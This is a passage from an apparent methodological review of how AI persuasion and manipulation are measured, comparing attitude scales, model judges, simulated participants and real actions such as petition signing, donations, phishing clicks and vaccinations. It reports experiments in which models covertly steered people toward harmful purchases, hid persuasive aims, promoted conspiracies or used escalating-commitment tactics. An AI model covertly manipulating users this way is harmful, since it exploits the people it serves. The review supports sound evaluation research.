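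With belief scales, people don't have to judge how much their own views changed, but they can still move the slider without changing their minds. Some may move it a few points out of politeness after ten minutes with a courteous chatbot. Others may guess the study's aim, which isn't hard when the same question appears before and after an argument for one side, and report the change they think the researchers want or deliberately report the opposite.

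People may also use the scale differently the second time. A participant might call a theory 80% likely, then hear how much evidence a confident believer would cite, and decide that 65% better describes the same belief.

A control group removes a bias such as politeness only if the bias is equally strong in both groups. Suppose one in five chatbot users raises their belief rating by 20 points out of politeness, while nobody who reads a leaflet does. The chatbot then appears to raise belief by 4 points more than the leaflet on average, although neither changed anyone's mind. Politeness on this scale couldn't explain the 20-point shifts in some conspiracy experiments, but it could explain a small difference between two models if one is friendlier. The flip cards in Google DeepMind's study have the same weakness as the leaflet, because their readers have no conversation partner to please.

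Researchers can reduce the problem by giving the control group an equally friendly conversation about something else. They can also repeat the question days later, in a survey that doesn't mention the chatbot. A change that still appears with both checks in place is more likely to be a change in belief.

### Language models as judges

A language model can rate thousands of messages in a few hours, but its ratings have to predict how people react. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested whether they do, using posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions and publicly mark replies that succeed. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight models then judged each reply separately, playing the person who had written the post.

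The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 59% of the time and the worst 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. After correction for chance, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 1 is perfect. These scores are too low to support much confidence in a model's verdict on a single message. They don't show that models are worse judges than people, because another person might also struggle to predict a stranger's reaction.

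Adding more models might not help, because the models agreed with one another much more than with the humans. They also shared some preferences that people lacked. For example, replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. Chen and colleagues also found that models gave too little weight to emotional appeals, which would be a serious flaw in a judge of manipulation. This finding is tentative because only about 1% of the replies relied on emotion alone.

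### Simulated participants as surrogates

Researchers can also give a model a profile, such as a person's age, education and politics, and have it go through the whole experiment. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) study this method in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*. A/B tests are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product. They treat the simulated response as a surrogate for the human one and work out when the results would reveal a real effect.

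In the notation of the medical tests, Z is the treatment, S is now the simulated response and T the human response. X stands for the characteristics in the profile. Two conditions must hold:

- Surrogacy: T ⊥ Z | S, X. This is Prentice's independence criterion, applied among people with the same characteristics.
- Comparability: the relationship between simulated and human responses is the same in the new experiment as in the earlier ones that researchers used to measure it.

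The simulated responses need not match the human ones. Researchers can use earlier experiments to estimate μ(x, s), the average human response among people with characteristics x and simulated response s. They then convert every simulated response in the new experiment and compare the groups:

effect = average of μ(X, S) with the chatbot − average of μ(X, S) without it

Suppose every simulated participant ends with a score of 70 with a chatbot and 50 without it, a simulated effect of 20 points. If earlier data show that people with a simulated score of 70 actually score 56 on average, and those with a simulated score of 50 actually average 50, the predicted human effect is 6 points.

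Simulations have particular difficulty meeting Prentice's criterion. Unlike blood pressure, which can cause a stroke, a simulated participant's response can't cause a real participant to believe anything, so the simulation must capture every way the chatbot affects people. If a chatbot persuades partly by tiring its users, and the simulated users don't tire, the converted scores will miss that part of the effect however many simulations the researchers run.

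Random variation in a model's answers can also bias the estimate towards zero. Persson and colleagues recommend running each simulated participant several times and averaging the answers, but this can't correct a systematic difference between models and people.

Comparability with earlier experiments is hardest to defend for a new kind of treatment, because those experiments tested nothing like it. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* adds that a conversion from simulated to human results may stop working when the provider updates the model. The lack of comparable experiments is especially serious for manipulation research. Simulated participants are most attractive for tests too dangerous to run on people, so researchers have no human results from those tests to calibrate against.

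### Simulated and human effects compared

The most favourable evidence comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, in which Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Simulated and actual effects correlated at 0.85 across 476 treatment effects. O'Keefe's objection doesn't apply to this correlation because it compares treatments rather than people. However, a later version of the study reports that the simulations systematically overestimated the size of effects. The correlations were also lower in 15 megastudies, which are more similar to ranking chatbots because they test many treatments side by side.

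Other studies also find that simulations predict the direction of an effect better than its size. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, repeated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o. The direction matched the human result in all three experiments on individuals and in five of six comparisons involving groups. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy for 276 experiments in real-world settings. Predictions were less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

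Feroz and Kunst gave the softened MSNBC headlines to simulated Republicans with the same profiles as their human readers. The human readers showed no effect, but simulations with six different OpenAI models all showed clear effects. In a second experiment, a deeper rewriting of the headlines did increase real conservatives' trust, but the simulated effects were significantly larger on some measures. Three models also wrongly predicted that the rewriting would put liberals off.

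All six models predicted the strongest effects among people who identified most with their political group, a pattern the human participants did not show. Such errors make simulations a poor way to identify who is most vulnerable to manipulation. Smith (2026) similarly reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

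Evaluators can't correct for exaggeration with a standard discount, because simulations sometimes understate effects. In the Spotify researchers' test on news headlines, unconverted simulated responses showed an effect only 39% as large as the human one.

Checking that a simulation reproduces a familiar human pattern is not enough to validate it either. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), in which models persuade only other models, tests whether simulated people are more easily persuaded by those who resemble them. For nearly every model, persuasion was higher when the personas shared half their attributes than when they shared none. But a model could have learned this pattern from writing about psychology and still respond to a new tactic quite differently from a person.

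van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated participants unreliable as substitutes and propose using models' predictions alongside human data instead. Zhu and colleagues found that adding simulated responses sometimes improved estimates from an unrepresentative human sample. Spotify also suggests using predictions to discard weak ideas before testing the rest on users. This is reasonable for headlines but riskier for manipulation, because evaluators would never test a tactic that works on people but not on models.

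## From changed attitudes to actions

A person who comes to support a cause after talking with a chatbot may still do nothing about it, while someone who has supported it for years may act only because the chatbot asked. An attitude scale would show a change only in the first person. Evaluators who use attitudes as a surrogate for actions therefore need to know whether the conversations that change attitudes most also lead to the most action.

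### Experiments with real petitions

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. They randomly assigned each person a cause, such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs on farms. In most conversations, the AI tried to persuade the participant to sign a petition for that cause without revealing this aim. About a fifth of participants, the control group, talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling, so politeness towards a chatbot can't easily explain the results. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it before and after the conversation, which lasted about seven minutes on average.

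In the first experiment, the researchers combined five models with three kinds of instructions, making 15 conditions. They told the model to give facts about the issue, to give facts about the organisation, or to follow a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200. In the second experiment, they used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare eight persuasion strategies. The table gives the average difference between people who had a persuasive conversation and the control group.

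| Action | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation, not an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points | – |
| Clicks to raise money (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | – |

Donations rose by about 8 pence per person. The increase in clicks depended heavily on one petition, about child poverty, and was no longer statistically significant without it. The effects on signing were large and fairly consistent across causes, but signing a petition may be a poor predictor of more demanding actions.

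Attitudes changed much less. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The effect ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations across strategies, and for some it was too small to detect. Yet every strategy raised the signing rate by at least 16 percentage points.

This is a serious problem for safety claims based on attitudes. An evaluator who tested one of the weaker strategies with only an attitude scale could have reported that the AI had no detectable influence, when it was getting about one more person in six to sign. Attitudes may have changed too little to detect, but such a small average change seems unlikely to account for so many signatures.

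### Comparing effects across conditions

An attitude scale can rank models or prompts by their influence on actions only if effects on attitudes and effects on actions are associated at the trial level. In the first experiment, effects on petition support and signing correlated at 0.05 across the 15 conditions. In the second, the correlation was 0.18 across the eight strategies. Squaring these correlations gives trial-level R² values of less than 0.01 and about 0.03, respectively.

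The first of these analyses was exploratory, but the researchers preregistered the second. They conclude that studies comparing persuasion methods by their effects on attitudes may be misleading about behaviour and urgently need to measure it too.

That is good advice, but the correlations are much less certain than the number of participants suggests. For this question, each condition counts as a single observation. A standard approximation converts the correlation r into a quantity z, whose uncertainty depends only on the number of conditions, n:

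z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

In the first experiment, r = 0.05 gives z = 0.05, and n = 15 gives a standard error of 1/√12, or 0.29. The 95% interval for z is 0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.29, which runs from −0.52 to 0.62. Converting both ends back gives an interval for the correlation from −0.47 to 0.55. In the second experiment, where r = 0.18 and n = 8, the same steps give an interval from −0.60 to 0.79.

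At the top of the second interval, R² would be 0.62, close to the 0.64 that Lassere and colleagues found for diastolic blood pressure and stroke. At the bottom of the interval, the strategies that changed attitudes most would tend to produce the fewest signatures. If both experiments estimate the same underlying correlation, combining them narrows the interval to roughly −0.37 to 0.51. On these figures, a strong association looks unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

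The effects on signing also differed little between conditions, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict. In the second experiment, the effects ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. The strategies differed by more than chance would usually produce, but not by much. The first experiment had only about 430 people per condition, so chance could move each signing rate by around four points in either direction. Such sampling error pulls a correlation towards zero, and neither figure is corrected for it. The experiments therefore give no support for ranking prompts by their effects on attitudes, but they don't show that the true correlation is zero.

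### The role of information

Participants' reports of how much they learned give stronger evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things than the two correlations do. These reports were collected after the conversation. In the first experiment, conditions in which people reported learning more had larger effects on petition support (r = 0.87) but not on signing (r = −0.15). By the same approximation, the intervals are 0.64 to 0.96 and −0.62 to 0.39, which don't overlap. The second experiment produced almost the same correlations, but the intervals are much wider because it had only eight strategies.

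Self-reported learning is a weak measure, since people may say they learned a lot from anyone who convinced them. But the researchers also varied the model's instructions at random, so their effects can be compared directly. In the first experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised petition support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the randomly chosen prompts. The effects on signing were about the same, at 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, the fact-based strategy was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for signing.

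The fact-based strategy still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, about four-fifths of the average for the other strategies. All the strategies increased signing, and this one increased it least, so training a model to use fewer facts would probably reduce its effect on attitudes much more than its effect on signatures.

### Persuasion and mobilisation

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, in the narrow sense of changing minds, from mobilisation, or getting people to act on views they already hold. Hackenburg and colleagues found signs of both. Effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, and effects on signing among those who did.

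The researchers checked whether the pattern arose because supporters had already rated the petition near the top of the scale and could not go much higher. They concluded that this did not explain it, but the analysis was exploratory and needs repeating.

An invented example shows how mobilisation can make an attitude scale rank two chatbots wrongly. Suppose 1,000 people hear about a petition and 400 of them already support it. Without a chatbot, 25% of the supporters sign and nobody else does, giving 100 signatures. Chatbot A persuades 60 of the others to support the petition, and they sign at the same 25% rate, adding 15 signatures. Chatbot B changes nobody's opinion but raises the signing rate among existing supporters to 50%, adding 100 signatures. Support rises by six percentage points with A and not at all with B, but B produces nearly seven times as many additional signatures.

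Several strategies in the second experiment resembled chatbot B's. In one, the model helped people plan when, where and how they would sign, which raised signing by 21.2 percentage points. In another, the model led people through increasingly specific commitments, from shared values to an explicit pledge, which raised signing by 20.6 points. Neither strategy depends on making a better case for the cause. Letting the model choose freely among all the strategies was the most effective approach and raised signing by 23.7 points.

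Help with planning is often harmless, and someone who wants to sign a petition may welcome it. Asking for a series of increasingly large commitments is closer to manipulation, because people may agree to the last one mainly to be consistent with the earlier ones. Google DeepMind didn't include this tactic among the eight cues it counted, so a model that relied on it could do well on both a cue count and an attitude scale.

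Mobilisation could also matter for more serious harms. Someone might already be convinced that a supplement works better than her heart medicine but still take the medicine out of habit. If a chatbot then helped her plan how to stop taking it, her belief score would barely change because it was already near the top of the scale, and the evaluation would miss the conversation that put her at risk.

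### Earlier evidence that attitudes and actions move together

Research on ordinary persuasive messages gives much more support for using attitudes as a surrogate for behaviour. O'Keefe, whose 2018 review found that ratings of persuasiveness were a poor way to choose between messages, later compared messages' effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* covers 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, such as stressing the gains from acting or the losses from not acting. The relative effectiveness of messages was similar on all three outcomes, and intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour.

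*Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* reports that the message with the larger effect on attitudes also had the larger effect on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons (82%), and on intentions in 102 of 109 (94%). In a simulation, these percentages corresponded to correlations of at least 0.85 between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour or intentions.

A formula gives nearly the same answer and makes the two bodies of research easier to compare. If effects on two outcomes follow a bell-shaped distribution and correlate at r across messages, the chance that two randomly chosen messages come in the same order on both is:

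½ + arcsin(r) / π

With a correlation of 0.84, an evaluator would pick the correct one of two conditions 82% of the time. With the correlations of 0.05 and 0.18 from the petition experiments, an evaluator who used attitudes to pick the condition that produced more signatures would be right about 52% and 56% of the time, little better than chance.

The 82% figure comes from only 60 comparisons, so it is less certain than the total of 317 studies suggests. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 89%, which corresponds to correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. The lower end is just above the interval for the first petition experiment and well inside the interval for the second.

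Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, examined how much behaviour changes when an intervention changes people's intentions. They combined 47 experiments in which people randomly assigned to a treatment formed stronger intentions than a comparison group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. So the average person in the treatment group had stronger intentions than about 75% of the comparison group, and did more of the behaviour than about 64%.

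Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, set these results beside later reviews. All the effects below are in standard deviations.

| Experiments | Effect on attitudes or intentions | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 87 interventions that changed attitudes | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 47 experiments that changed intentions | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 25 experiments that changed intentions about exercise or diet | 0.64 | 0.41 |
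| 11 experiments on intentions to exercise | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 15 experiments that did not detectably change intentions | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Behaviour tends to change when attitudes and intentions change, but not by a fixed proportion. The effect on behaviour was about four-fifths of the effect on attitudes in the first row and only a third of the effect on intentions in the fourth. Some of the shortfall may be an artefact, because Webb and Sheeran included an experiment among the 47 only if its effect on intentions was statistically significant, which favours experiments where chance exaggerated that effect. In the last row, behaviour changed even though intentions barely did.

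The 47 experiments also provide something close to a trial-level association. Experiments with larger effects on intentions tended to have larger effects on behaviour, with a correlation of 0.57 (interval about 0.34 to 0.74, by the approximation used above). This interval overlaps with those from both petition experiments, so chance could explain part of the apparent conflict.

### Possible explanations for the conflict

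The studies asked about different attitudes. Conner and Norman explain that researchers who want to predict behaviour usually measure attitudes towards the behaviour itself, for example by asking people whether "my avoiding red meat" would be good or bad. Hackenburg and colleagues instead asked about support for the petition and its organisation. A person can favour voting reform and still think online petitions are a waste of time. If evaluators asked what people thought of signing, or how likely they were to sign, the answers might predict signatures better. The next experiment of this kind could easily test this.

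The conditions also varied in different ways. Stressing gains instead of losses changes how a message makes its case, and a more convincing case may increase both support and action. Hackenburg and colleagues included strategies for turning existing support into action. When an experiment includes both kinds of strategy, attitudes are likely to predict action less well. This can't be the whole explanation, because two of the three kinds of instructions in the first experiment relied on information, and the correlation was still close to zero.

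Small differences in persuasiveness make messages hard to rank in any study. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 message variations. The correlation between which version people saw and how far it persuaded them was typically about 0.10. At that size, a person who saw the better version would be more persuaded than a person who saw the worse one about 56% of the time. For a typical variation, the range of results expected from the next study included both positive and negative values, so the version that was better on average could do worse in a new study.

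But the studies that support using attitudes as a surrogate also compared versions of a message, so their differences were presumably small too, and attitudes still predicted the better version 82% of the time. Shared sampling error may explain some of this agreement. If the group that reads message A happens to include more enthusiastic people, it will score higher on both attitudes and behaviour, so both outcomes will favour message A even if neither message had any effect. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for people's support before the conversation, which removes much of this false agreement.

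Conner and Norman note that the link between attitudes and behaviour also depends partly on whether researchers observe what people do or ask them about it. People who have just said that exercise is good may exaggerate when asked how much they exercised. This can't happen when researchers observe the behaviour themselves, for example by recording whether someone completed a petition.

None of these explanations has been tested directly with chatbots. For now, the earlier research gives us reason to expect some association between attitudes and actions, though the petition experiments suggest it may be too weak to rank prompts.

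### Comparing persuaders

Measuring attitudes may still be useful for comparing persuaders who differ a great deal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) reports experiments in which AI models and people tried to change participants' views on British policy questions in text conversations. On a 100-point scale, the AI moved attitudes 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, did.

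The AI's advantage seemed to come from how much information it could provide. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

The petition experiments suggest that information changes attitudes much more than actions, so this advantage might have disappeared when the AI asked for something. The researchers tested this in another experiment with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI by 21.3%, a difference of 14.7 percentage points (95%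 confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

The AI had about 1.9 times the canvassers' effect on attitudes and 3.2 times their effect on donations, so the attitude results alone would have understated its lead on donations.

This is encouraging for attitudes as a surrogate, but it is only one comparison, and two unrelated measures would agree half the time about which of two persuaders is better. The researchers also changed the AI's instructions between the two outcomes. They told it to provide information about the issue when measuring attitudes, and to explain what each donation would achieve when measuring donations. They chose the donation instructions because that approach had worked for actions in the petition experiments. Nobody knows whether the instructions that succeeded on attitudes would also have succeeded on donations.

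A surrogate could plausibly rank persuaders correctly and still fail to rank prompts. Writing fluently, answering quickly and knowing the subject help a persuader both change opinions and raise donations. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion mechanisms they were asked about, including emotional appeal and help with planning, although some may simply have given higher ratings to whoever convinced them. Prompts for the same model are more likely to involve a trade-off between changing opinions and raising donations. In a ten-minute conversation, a model that uses its messages for statistics has less room to ask for a commitment.

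Developers usually need to compare one AI model with another, which may be harder than comparing an AI with a canvasser. The first petition experiment gives little reason for confidence, because its 15 conditions included five models and attitudes did not predict signatures.

In the June study, the effects also depended on when they were measured. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on attitudes among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. Participants from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

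An attitude score taken minutes after a conversation is better suited to predicting immediate actions than later ones. Conner and Norman describe a study in which the correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and 0.27 among those whose intentions changed. A brief change of mind is enough for a scam that asks for a bank transfer during the conversation, but the change has to last if the scam depends on a payment next month.

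### Belief in conspiracies and willingness to post

The petition experiments changed people's actions a lot but their attitudes only a little. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) found nearly the opposite. Belief in the conspiracy rose sharply, but the share of people willing to post in favour of it rose too little to rule out chance.

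There probably was some increase. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 narrowly missed significance. A rough calculation from the published significance tests, pooling the three models that raised belief, gives a rise of about 8 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 14).

The two effects can't be compared directly because one is measured in points of belief and the other in the percentage of people willing to post. A better comparison is between participants who heard the case for the conspiracy and those who heard the case against it. For the three models that usually followed their instructions, belief moved by about 20 points on average, whichever side the model argued. Yet when models followed their instructions, arguing against the conspiracy changed what people would post about three times as much as arguing for it. Across all four models, hearing the case against reduced the share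 who would publish a post supporting the conspiracy by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would publish one opposing it by 22.

Changes in belief of the same size thus affected posting very differently depending on their direction. An evaluator who estimated from the debunking conversations how much posting changes with each point of belief, and applied that estimate to the conversations promoting conspiracies, would have predicted far too many conspiracy posts.

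The conversations also seem to have affected posting partly through something other than belief. Among participants whose belief did not move towards the AI's position, the AI still had a larger effect on posting when it argued against the conspiracy than when it argued for it. This conflicts with Prentice's requirement that the treatment make no further difference among people with the same value of the surrogate. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it groups participants by how their beliefs changed after random assignment, but it suggests that the conversations affected people's caution as well as their beliefs.

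Costello and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to share claims that might be false, partly because it can damage their reputation. If so, belief could still predict private acts better than public ones. Someone who believes a vaccine is dangerous may be too embarrassed to post about it but still skip the appointment. The experiment also used imaginary posts, so it measured intention rather than action.

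After the corrective conversation, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy believed it less, on average, than they had at the start. A belief score from the middle of the session would therefore have poorly predicted what they believed when they left.

The chatbot that corrected participants had the full transcript of their first conversation, including the instructions to the model that had promoted the conspiracy, so it could answer each false claim. People outside a study seldom get such a thorough correction. Participants did not write another post afterwards, so the experiments don't show whether the correction would have changed what they shared. The correction also could not have undone anything they had already signed, posted or paid for.

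## From small or hypothetical actions to costly ones

A click or a donation shows that someone acted, which a belief score can't show. Evaluators usually use such actions as surrogates for more consequential ones, such as moving savings or stopping a medicine. The table orders common measures by how serious the consequences are for the person.

| Action | Cost to the person | How it differs from a harmful act |
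|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option in an invented scenario | Nothing | Nobody receives what they chose |
| Clicking a link | A moment | Harm usually takes further steps |
| Signing a real petition | A few minutes, a name and an email address | The signature seldom hurts the signer |
| Giving up part of a study bonus | Usually a few pounds at most | The money arrived minutes earlier, and the loss has a low ceiling |
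| Spending one's own money | Whatever the person pays | The sum may be small or refundable |
| A repeated or irreversible act, such as giving up a treatment | Savings or health | Little, if the act goes badly |

Measures that cost participants more aren't always more realistic. An employee who clicks a link in a simulated scam email pays nothing but thinks the email is real. Participants in the Google DeepMind study could give up real money, but the organisations and funds were fictitious.

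### Harmful options without consequences

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave participants clearly harmful options, but participants lost nothing by choosing them. Each of the 233 participants worked through three scenarios about either purchases or emotional problems. In one scenario, an imaginary user wanted a fitness tracker. One option fitted the user's needs and budget. Another looked like a scam, with a low price, few or no reviews and availability only by advance order. A third cost more than the user could afford, and a fourth was cheap at first but required a subscription that eventually exceeded the budget. The emotional scenarios, such as a conflict with a close friend, offered one constructive response and three unhelpful ones: withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

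Participants rated the four options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the model was set up to help them. Another was set up to covertly steer them towards a particular harmful option, and a third was set up the same way but also given a list of psychological tactics.

| Change in the top-rated option | Helpful version | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
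|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases:** to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| To the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| **Emotional problems:** to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| To the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the helpful version and 62.3% for the hidden aim, but the effect sizes in the results match the table. The gap is large with either set of figures. The harmful shifts include people who moved from one harmful option to another, so 61.4% is not the share of people the model talked out of a good choice.

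These results are good evidence that a hidden aim changes what people say they would choose, but much weaker evidence about what people would buy. Participants earned about £8 whatever they chose, and the budget belonged to a fictional person. A real buyer would have more reason to look up the seller, ask a friend or wait a week.

The tactics made no detectable difference to choices, but they may have made the model's motives more obvious. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of people who got the version with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those who got the version without them. With about 40 people in each group, chance could explain this difference. If the difference is real, the two versions might influence hypothetical choices equally but differ when people have money to lose and so act on their suspicions.

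Hypothetical choices can also understate a danger. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with a current physical or mental illness to protect them from distress. A healthy volunteer imagining a conflict might be harder to steer than someone in a real one who has told the chatbot about it and has nobody else to ask.

### From clicks to losses

Phishing gives a rare view of the whole path from a small action to a financial loss. In a typical attack, criminals email people a link to a fake website. Some recipients click it, some of those enter a password or bank details, and the criminals use these to take money.

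*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) followed real attacks on customers of a large financial company from October 2018 to September 2019. The researchers linked some people who visited fake websites to their accounts at the company. At least 7.42% of these people, about one in 13, later had a fraudulent transaction, on average five days after the visit. The researchers consider this a lower bound on the damage because they couldn't trace fraud against visitors they hadn't linked to an account. But they had no comparison group, so some of the fraud may have had another cause.

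They also cite earlier research in which 5–8% of recipients clicked links in mass phishing emails. A simple formula connects the two rates:

people who lose money = recipients × click rate × share of clickers who lose money

At these rates, 10,000 recipients would make 500 to 800 clicks, and about 37 to 59 people would have a fraudulent transaction. This estimate is rough because the rates come from different studies.

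The formula shows why clicks and losses may not rise by the same proportion. Suppose a language model writes an email that doubles the click rate from 5% to 10%. If the 500 additional clickers are more careful and lose money at half the rate of the others, the number of victims rises by only half, from about 37 to 56. If the email also makes people more trusting once they reach the website, the number could more than double. An evaluator who counted only clicks couldn't tell these cases apart.

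Clicks on advertisements can mislead in the same way. In an invented example, an advertisement that promises a free gift gets 1,000 clicks and 10 sales, while one that states the price gets 300 clicks and 30 sales. Ranking them by clicks puts the one with fewer sales first, because the free gift attracts curious people and the price puts off people who are unlikely to buy.

What people do after the click is more informative. In the phishing data, some visitors loaded more pages than average on the fake website and then returned to the company's real one, presumably after filling in forms. They were about ten times as likely as others to suffer a fraudulent withdrawal. This is an individual-level association, so it doesn't prove that an email that leads people to load more pages will cause more losses.

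The danger of a click also depends on other protections. Browsers warn people who follow a link to a known phishing site, but only after someone has detected the site. Oest and colleagues estimate that attacks were less than half as effective two hours after detection as just before it. The email and the click were the same, but more people saw a warning before they could enter a password. A measured relationship between clicks and losses could therefore change when browsers improve.

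Clicks are better suited to some safety claims. People must reach a fake website before they can type a password into it, so an email that gets no clicks can't cause losses that way. It could still cause losses in other ways, such as by persuading someone to phone a number. If an attack installs malicious software as soon as the page opens, a click may be enough to cause the harm.

### Clicks in staff training

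Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and show training material to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this practice with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Over eight months in 2023, employees received simulated emails from a set of ten. The organisation randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked.

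Training reduced the average share of people who clicked by only 2%. The choice of email mattered far more, with click rates ranging from 1–2% for dull emails to more than 30% for others. An evaluator who compared two AI models using emails about different subjects could therefore mistake a difference between subjects for a difference between models.

Whether someone clicks on a single email is also weak evidence of how vulnerable they are. Over 56% of employees clicked at least once during the study, and avoiding one email did not strongly predict avoiding later ones. If researchers tested each person once and labelled those who didn't click as resistant, they would mislabel many of them.

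The trial also casts doubt on a simpler measure, test performance. In earlier laboratory studies, people usually scored better on security quizzes after training, or became better at picking phishing emails out of a set. But at UC San Diego Health, employees who had recently completed their annual security training were no less likely to click than those who had completed it earlier.

Attention may explain part of the difference. Laboratory participants read the material because the study requires it. At the healthcare organisation, over half of the training sessions that followed a click ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter of them. Ho and colleagues found that employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click later, but those employees may already have been more careful.

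### Intentions online and vaccinations in practice

Researchers can't ethically try to talk people into harmful acts that take significant effort or commitment, but they can study beneficial acts that do. Getting vaccinated takes an appointment, a journey and an irreversible injection. In autumn 2022, researchers working with UCLA Health, a Californian health system, sent patients either one of 14 text messages about a new COVID-19 booster or no message. They used vaccination records to see who got the booster within four weeks. The analysis covered 314,824 patients. Among patients sent no message, 12.4% got the booster, and the messages raised this by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

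Besides reminding people, some of the messages explained how the new booster differed from earlier vaccines, who was eligible or how serious the disease could be, or complimented patients on having completed their first course. At the same time, the researchers showed these messages to 1,774 American adults in an online experiment. Compared with a simple message, the additions raised people's intention to get the booster by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and people rated these messages as more persuasive.

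Among patients, the same additions made no detectable difference. Booster rates were between 0.1 percentage points lower and 0.3 points higher than with the simple message. For the messages with more information, a rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.9 points. A small benefit is possible, but an evaluator who relied on the online results would have expected a trial of this size to show a clear benefit.

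Another group of messages suggested getting the booster and a flu vaccine together. The researchers asked people to choose between the simple message and two messages with this suggestion. Of 40 people surveyed at behavioural science conferences, 85% predicted that one of the two would work better than the simple one, as did 93% of 498 members of the public. Online participants also rated the suggestion as more persuasive. But it did not detectably raise their intentions, and it did not raise vaccinations (−0.25 points, interval −0.83 to 0.34). In this case, measuring intentions was a better guide than expert forecasts or ratings of persuasiveness.

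Evidence from earlier practice predicted the results better. Messages that told patients to "claim your dose" had done well in a previous trial at UCLA Health, and they again led to more vaccinations than messages without the phrase, by about 0.8 points. The comparison was exploratory, and it was an easy test of whether results carry over because the organisation was the same and the behaviour almost the same.

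The online results seem to conflict with Webb and Sheeran's review, in which experiments that raised intentions also tended to change behaviour. Those experiments measured both outcomes in the same study, whereas the booster research measured intentions in paid online participants who had just read the message, and vaccinations in patients who may have barely glanced at it on their phones and had probably seen many similar messages. The gap between intentions and vaccinations could come from people not acting on their intentions, from differences between the two groups, or from how closely they read the message. The trials can't separate these explanations.

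Most manipulation evaluations have all three weaknesses. They pay people to take part, require their attention, and measure what they say or do immediately afterward. The booster research also shows why evaluators seldom do better. The online experiment detected its effects with fewer than 2,000 people, whereas the trials needed over 100 times as many people and access to a health system's records.

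### Agreement between laboratory and field experiments

Other comparisons are more favourable to small experiments. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, looked for social science studies that tested similar questions in a laboratory and in an everyday setting. They kept 12 pairs of studies from about 80 articles, with 21 pairs of effects. The topics included political advertising, bribery, and how competition affects effort. One pair compared hypothetical donations in the laboratory with real ones.

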